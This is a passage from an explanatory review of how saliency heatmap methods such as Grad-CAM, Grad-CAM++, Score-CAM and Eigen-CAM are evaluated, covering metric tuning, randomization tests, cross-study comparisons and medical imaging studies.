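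Kaczmarek and colleagues tune their heatmaps more directly. Their method, MetaCAM, adds up the heatmaps of several methods and keeps only the brightest pixels. For each picture, they try different cutoffs for how many pixels to keep and choose the one with the best ROAD score. They then use ROAD to compare the methods. In one example, MetaCAM scored 0.393, while eleven individual methods ranged from −0.101 to 0.172. The researchers also tune the individual methods the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but ROAD still isn't an independent check because it was used for the tuning.

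When a heatmap is chosen to optimize a measure, a high score on that measure mainly shows that the optimization worked. Evidence that the heatmap is faithful has to come from a test that wasn't used to choose it. Such tests can give very different results. Opti-CAM, for example, does best on Average Drop but worst on insertion and deletion.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 randomization test is less demanding, because it only requires the heatmap to change when the network's weights are randomized. Plain Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Grad-CAM failed it. According to Eshghi and colleagues, testers can also randomize the labels to see whether the heatmap depends on the relationship between pictures and classes.

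Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A method with random coefficients would pass, because its heatmap changes every time it runs. Eigen-CAM's result would depend on which layers the tester randomizes. It doesn't use the layers after the activation maps, so randomizing only those would leave its heatmap unchanged and it would fail. Randomizing the whole network would change the activation maps and let it pass, although it still couldn't explain any particular class.

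*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) therefore recommends randomization as only one of several checks on Grad-CAM. Researchers should also report which layer they used, run insertion and deletion tests, and compare the heatmaps with expert annotations.

### Comparisons under one protocol

Scores from different studies are seldom comparable. For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Opti-CAM paper reports an Average Drop of 12.2%, Cai 13.8%, Poppi and colleagues 33.0%, and Sahar and colleagues 54.1%. Studies may differ in the images they use, the class and score they explain, the layer they take the maps from, and how they scale the heatmap. These differences can affect scores more than the choice of method does.

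They can also reverse a ranking. The table compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 in the 2021 tests by Poppi's team and in Cai's 2025 tests, both of which used all 50,000 validation images.

| Tests and method | Average brightness (%) | Average Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Grad-CAM | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| 2021, Grad-CAM++ | 44.0 | 12.8 |
| 2025, Grad-CAM | 38.4 | 13.8 |
| 2025, Grad-CAM++ | 41.2 | 14.3 |

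In 2021 Grad-CAM++ seemed far better, but its heatmaps were also twice as bright. In Cai's tests, which used the ReST score, the two methods' heatmaps were about equally bright and Grad-CAM++'s advantage disappeared. Brightness probably explains much of the 2021 gap in Average Drop, but it can't explain the whole advantage, because Grad-CAM++ also had better insertion and deletion scores that year.

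Some results are consistent within a single protocol. When Cai's tests used maps from just before the final pooling, Grad-CAM beat random coefficients by around 30 points, which is far larger than the differences between sensible methods. Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on nine of the 12 networks, but the two were never more than about 2 points apart on ADCC.

Wang and colleagues, Poppi and colleagues, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues and the Opti-CAM paper also all found a lower Average Drop for Score-CAM than for Grad-CAM. But insertion results vary by study. With ResNet-50, Score-CAM was about 6 points ahead in the 2021 tests, while Grad-CAM was slightly ahead in both the Opti-CAM paper and the SyCAM experiments.

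Other results depend on the measure, even on the same network. In Cai's tests on VGG-16, XGrad-CAM had the lowest Average Drop, at 20.4%, and the highest Increase in Confidence, but a variant of ShapleyCAM that clips each gradient-times-activation product before adding up the channels had the best ADCC.

Such variants also did well where most methods failed. With maps from before the last attention step of the Swin Transformers, Grad-CAM did worse than random coefficients, but Grad-CAM with clipped products scored 65% to 69% on ADCC. Cai still distrusts the clipped version as an explanation, because methods that clip before the sum tend to highlight prominent objects whatever the target class. Finding the main object evidently helps in tests meant to measure faithfulness, probably because most pictures contain only one prominent object and the network needs it.

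The methods differ more clearly in running time than in accuracy. In Cai's tests, Score-CAM took more than 60 times as long as Grad-CAM. The slower methods are still practical for a single picture, but in a large comparison, testing the heatmaps adds more time. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per picture for a short deletion test, or 18 minutes on the full set for each formula they tried.

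### Experts and medical images

Medical researchers often compare many methods on one network, but the methods may be less distinct than they seem. *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography* (2025) compares all eleven methods in the pytorch-grad-cam library on a ResNet-18 trained on X-rays of animals. A standard ResNet-18 ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM must give the same heatmap on its final maps. If a comparison ranks them differently on such a network, the difference comes from the layer or the settings, not from the coefficients.

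*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares the original class activation map with Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, which also ends in pooling. After correction for the constant factor, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, compared with a peak value of 31.25.

Comparing heatmaps by eye gives even weaker evidence. In *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to training images for a network that classifies clusters of bacterial colonies by the number they contain, from zero to six. Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped little with the colonies, and Eigen-CAM's fit them best. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM often gives visually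 meaningful results, although it doesn't use the class.

In the bacterial study, the researchers had blacked out everything around each cluster, so the activations probably varied mostly on the colonies, which is the kind of pattern Eigen-CAM picks out. A heatmap that covers the cluster also can't show why the network counted four colonies and not three, which is what the researchers wanted to know. They saw no clear causal link between colony and class in any of the heatmaps and left heatmaps out of their next experiment. They based their main conclusion, that the larger clusters look too much alike, on the pattern of the network's errors, plots of its outputs and the results of retraining it on balanced data.

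Expert outlines are a firmer standard for localization. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), researchers compared maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM with outlines of brain tumors and judged those from Grad-CAM++ the most focused. They credit the separate weight that Grad-CAM++ gives each location. But their network was an InceptionResNetV2, which normally ends in average pooling. If they kept that ending, the gradient, and therefore the weight, was the same at every location within each final activation map. The advantage would then have to come from how Grad-CAM++ ranks the channels or from its lack of negative coefficients.

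*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) has a more careful design. It compares Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM heatmaps from six networks with expert tumor outlines on 165 test images. For 40 of these images, the researchers also measured how much of Grad-CAM's brightness fell on the tumor, on the whole brain and in the outer 10% of the image. Brightness near the border can reveal a shortcut that tumor overlap alone would miss. If the border takes 10% from each side, a uniform heatmap would have 36% of its brightness there, which is a useful baseline. The networks' grids vary in size, up to 32 × 32 locations, so differences between networks may partly reflect resolution.

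The same team prepared a rating form for neuroradiologists that hides which network produced each heatmap.

The prostate cancer study *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) looked for a faster replacement for occlusion maps, which take many passes through the network. The original class activation map took about 0.04 seconds. One pathologist reviewed heatmaps from this method and from HiResCAM on 87 tissue slides, without seeing the occlusion maps, so that they wouldn't influence him. He found that both methods picked out the patterns that indicate cancer, and that the original method also picked out patterns of non-cancerous tissue. This may be because the original formula has no ReLU and so keeps the evidence against cancer. The result is one person's judgment of whether the heatmaps look right, and it doesn't measure whether they improve a pathologist's diagnoses.

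The chest X-ray study uses a more practical test. It checks whether heatmaps can help catch a classifier's mistakes at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Researchers can then use the correct diagnosis to judge whether a heatmap was useful, instead of relying on how convincing it looks. In a network with average pooling, the sum of the signed heatmap's values is proportional to the class score minus a constant, so the sum adds no information beyond the score. The heatmap can therefore help flag additional errors only through the location of the evidence.
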